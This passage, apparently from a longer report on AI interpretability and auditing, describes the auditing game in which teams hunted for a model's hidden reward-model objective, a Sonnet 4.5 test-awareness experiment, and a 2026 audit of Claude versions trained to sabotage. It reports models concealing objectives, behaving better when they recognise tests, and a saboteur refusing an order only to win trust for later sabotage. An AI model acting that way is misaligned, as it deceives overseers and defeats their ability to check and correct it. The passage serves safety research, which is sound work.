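| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Questioning the model, then keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

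Team 1 was a single researcher in New York, who solved the problem before most of the original team's Californian members had woken up. The organisers then split the original team in two so that the others could continue. The researcher had given the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which latents it activated. After going through almost 200 latents, the researcher found one whose typical texts were about errors in reward models. Those texts were the planted documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts provided.

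Team 3 used the model but not its internals. One of its methods was to write the start of the model's answer as a private reminder to itself of what not to mention, then let the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for. But a search for an invented person's name led to the documents first, because the language model that wrote them kept reusing the same few names.

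The game does not show that SAEs determined the teams' results. The fastest team used them, but Team 2 also had them and needed three times as many hours as Team 3. Team 4 lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure cannot be attributed to a lack of interpretability tools. All three successful teams found the objective through the documents, and researchers can interpret an SAE latent partly because they can look up the training texts that activate it.

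Marks and colleagues then tried a simpler method, as the DeepMind team had. They used a small, freely available model to rank the training texts by similarity in meaning to Team 1's sentence. A planted document ranked 20th. This search never used the audited model, so it cannot have revealed anything hidden in that model. Team 1's latent might likewise have responded only to the topic of badly behaved AI.

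SAEs did better in further analysis. Searching with examples of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model added chocolate to a recipe, usually failed to find the documents, but the same examples activated revealing latents. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Across 100 ordinary conversations, 83 latents were active on that marker more than 90% of the time, and two of them concerned errors in reward models. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could read all 83 descriptions. This is the most promising result in the study, because it suggests that the model's representation of its own role included the hidden objective. But the researchers already knew the objective, and they thought of checking the marker only after they had noticed one of these latents there.

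The game was easier than a real audit because the training data stated the key facts outright. A real model might acquire an aim from many small influences, with no document for auditors to find. The model had also learned to hide its objective only in conversation, not from tools that read its activations. The game therefore tests Olah's expectation that auditing can work when a model isn't trying to deceive the tools, but not whether auditing can work when a model is. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that people outside Anthropic could test their own methods on it.

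### Audits before release

Anthropic has also inspected the internals of models before releasing them. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, describes a search for internal representations related to being tested. When the researchers suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the tests, the possibility that first made safety researchers distrust behavioural evidence. Suppressing a representation can also disturb a model in other ways, so the experiment does not establish how the model would behave if it believed a situation was real.

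Some of the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from an audit of models' behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions and ran a light version of the company's usual audit on all five. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to judge them.

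The researcher identified all five models correctly and gave each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being one. The automated agent's summary and scores exposed only one of them. For the other two, individual conversations contained plain evidence, but the agent lost it by averaging over thousands of conversations. Reading the most suspicious ones was enough to find it.

Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, so the audit did not test the situation for which safety researchers wanted interpretability. One conversation came close. A saboteur received an improper order to release another model and considered whether the situation was a test. It refused, reasoning that this might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. A loyal model would have given the same final answer, and the auditors could see the difference only because the saboteur had written out its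 reasoning.
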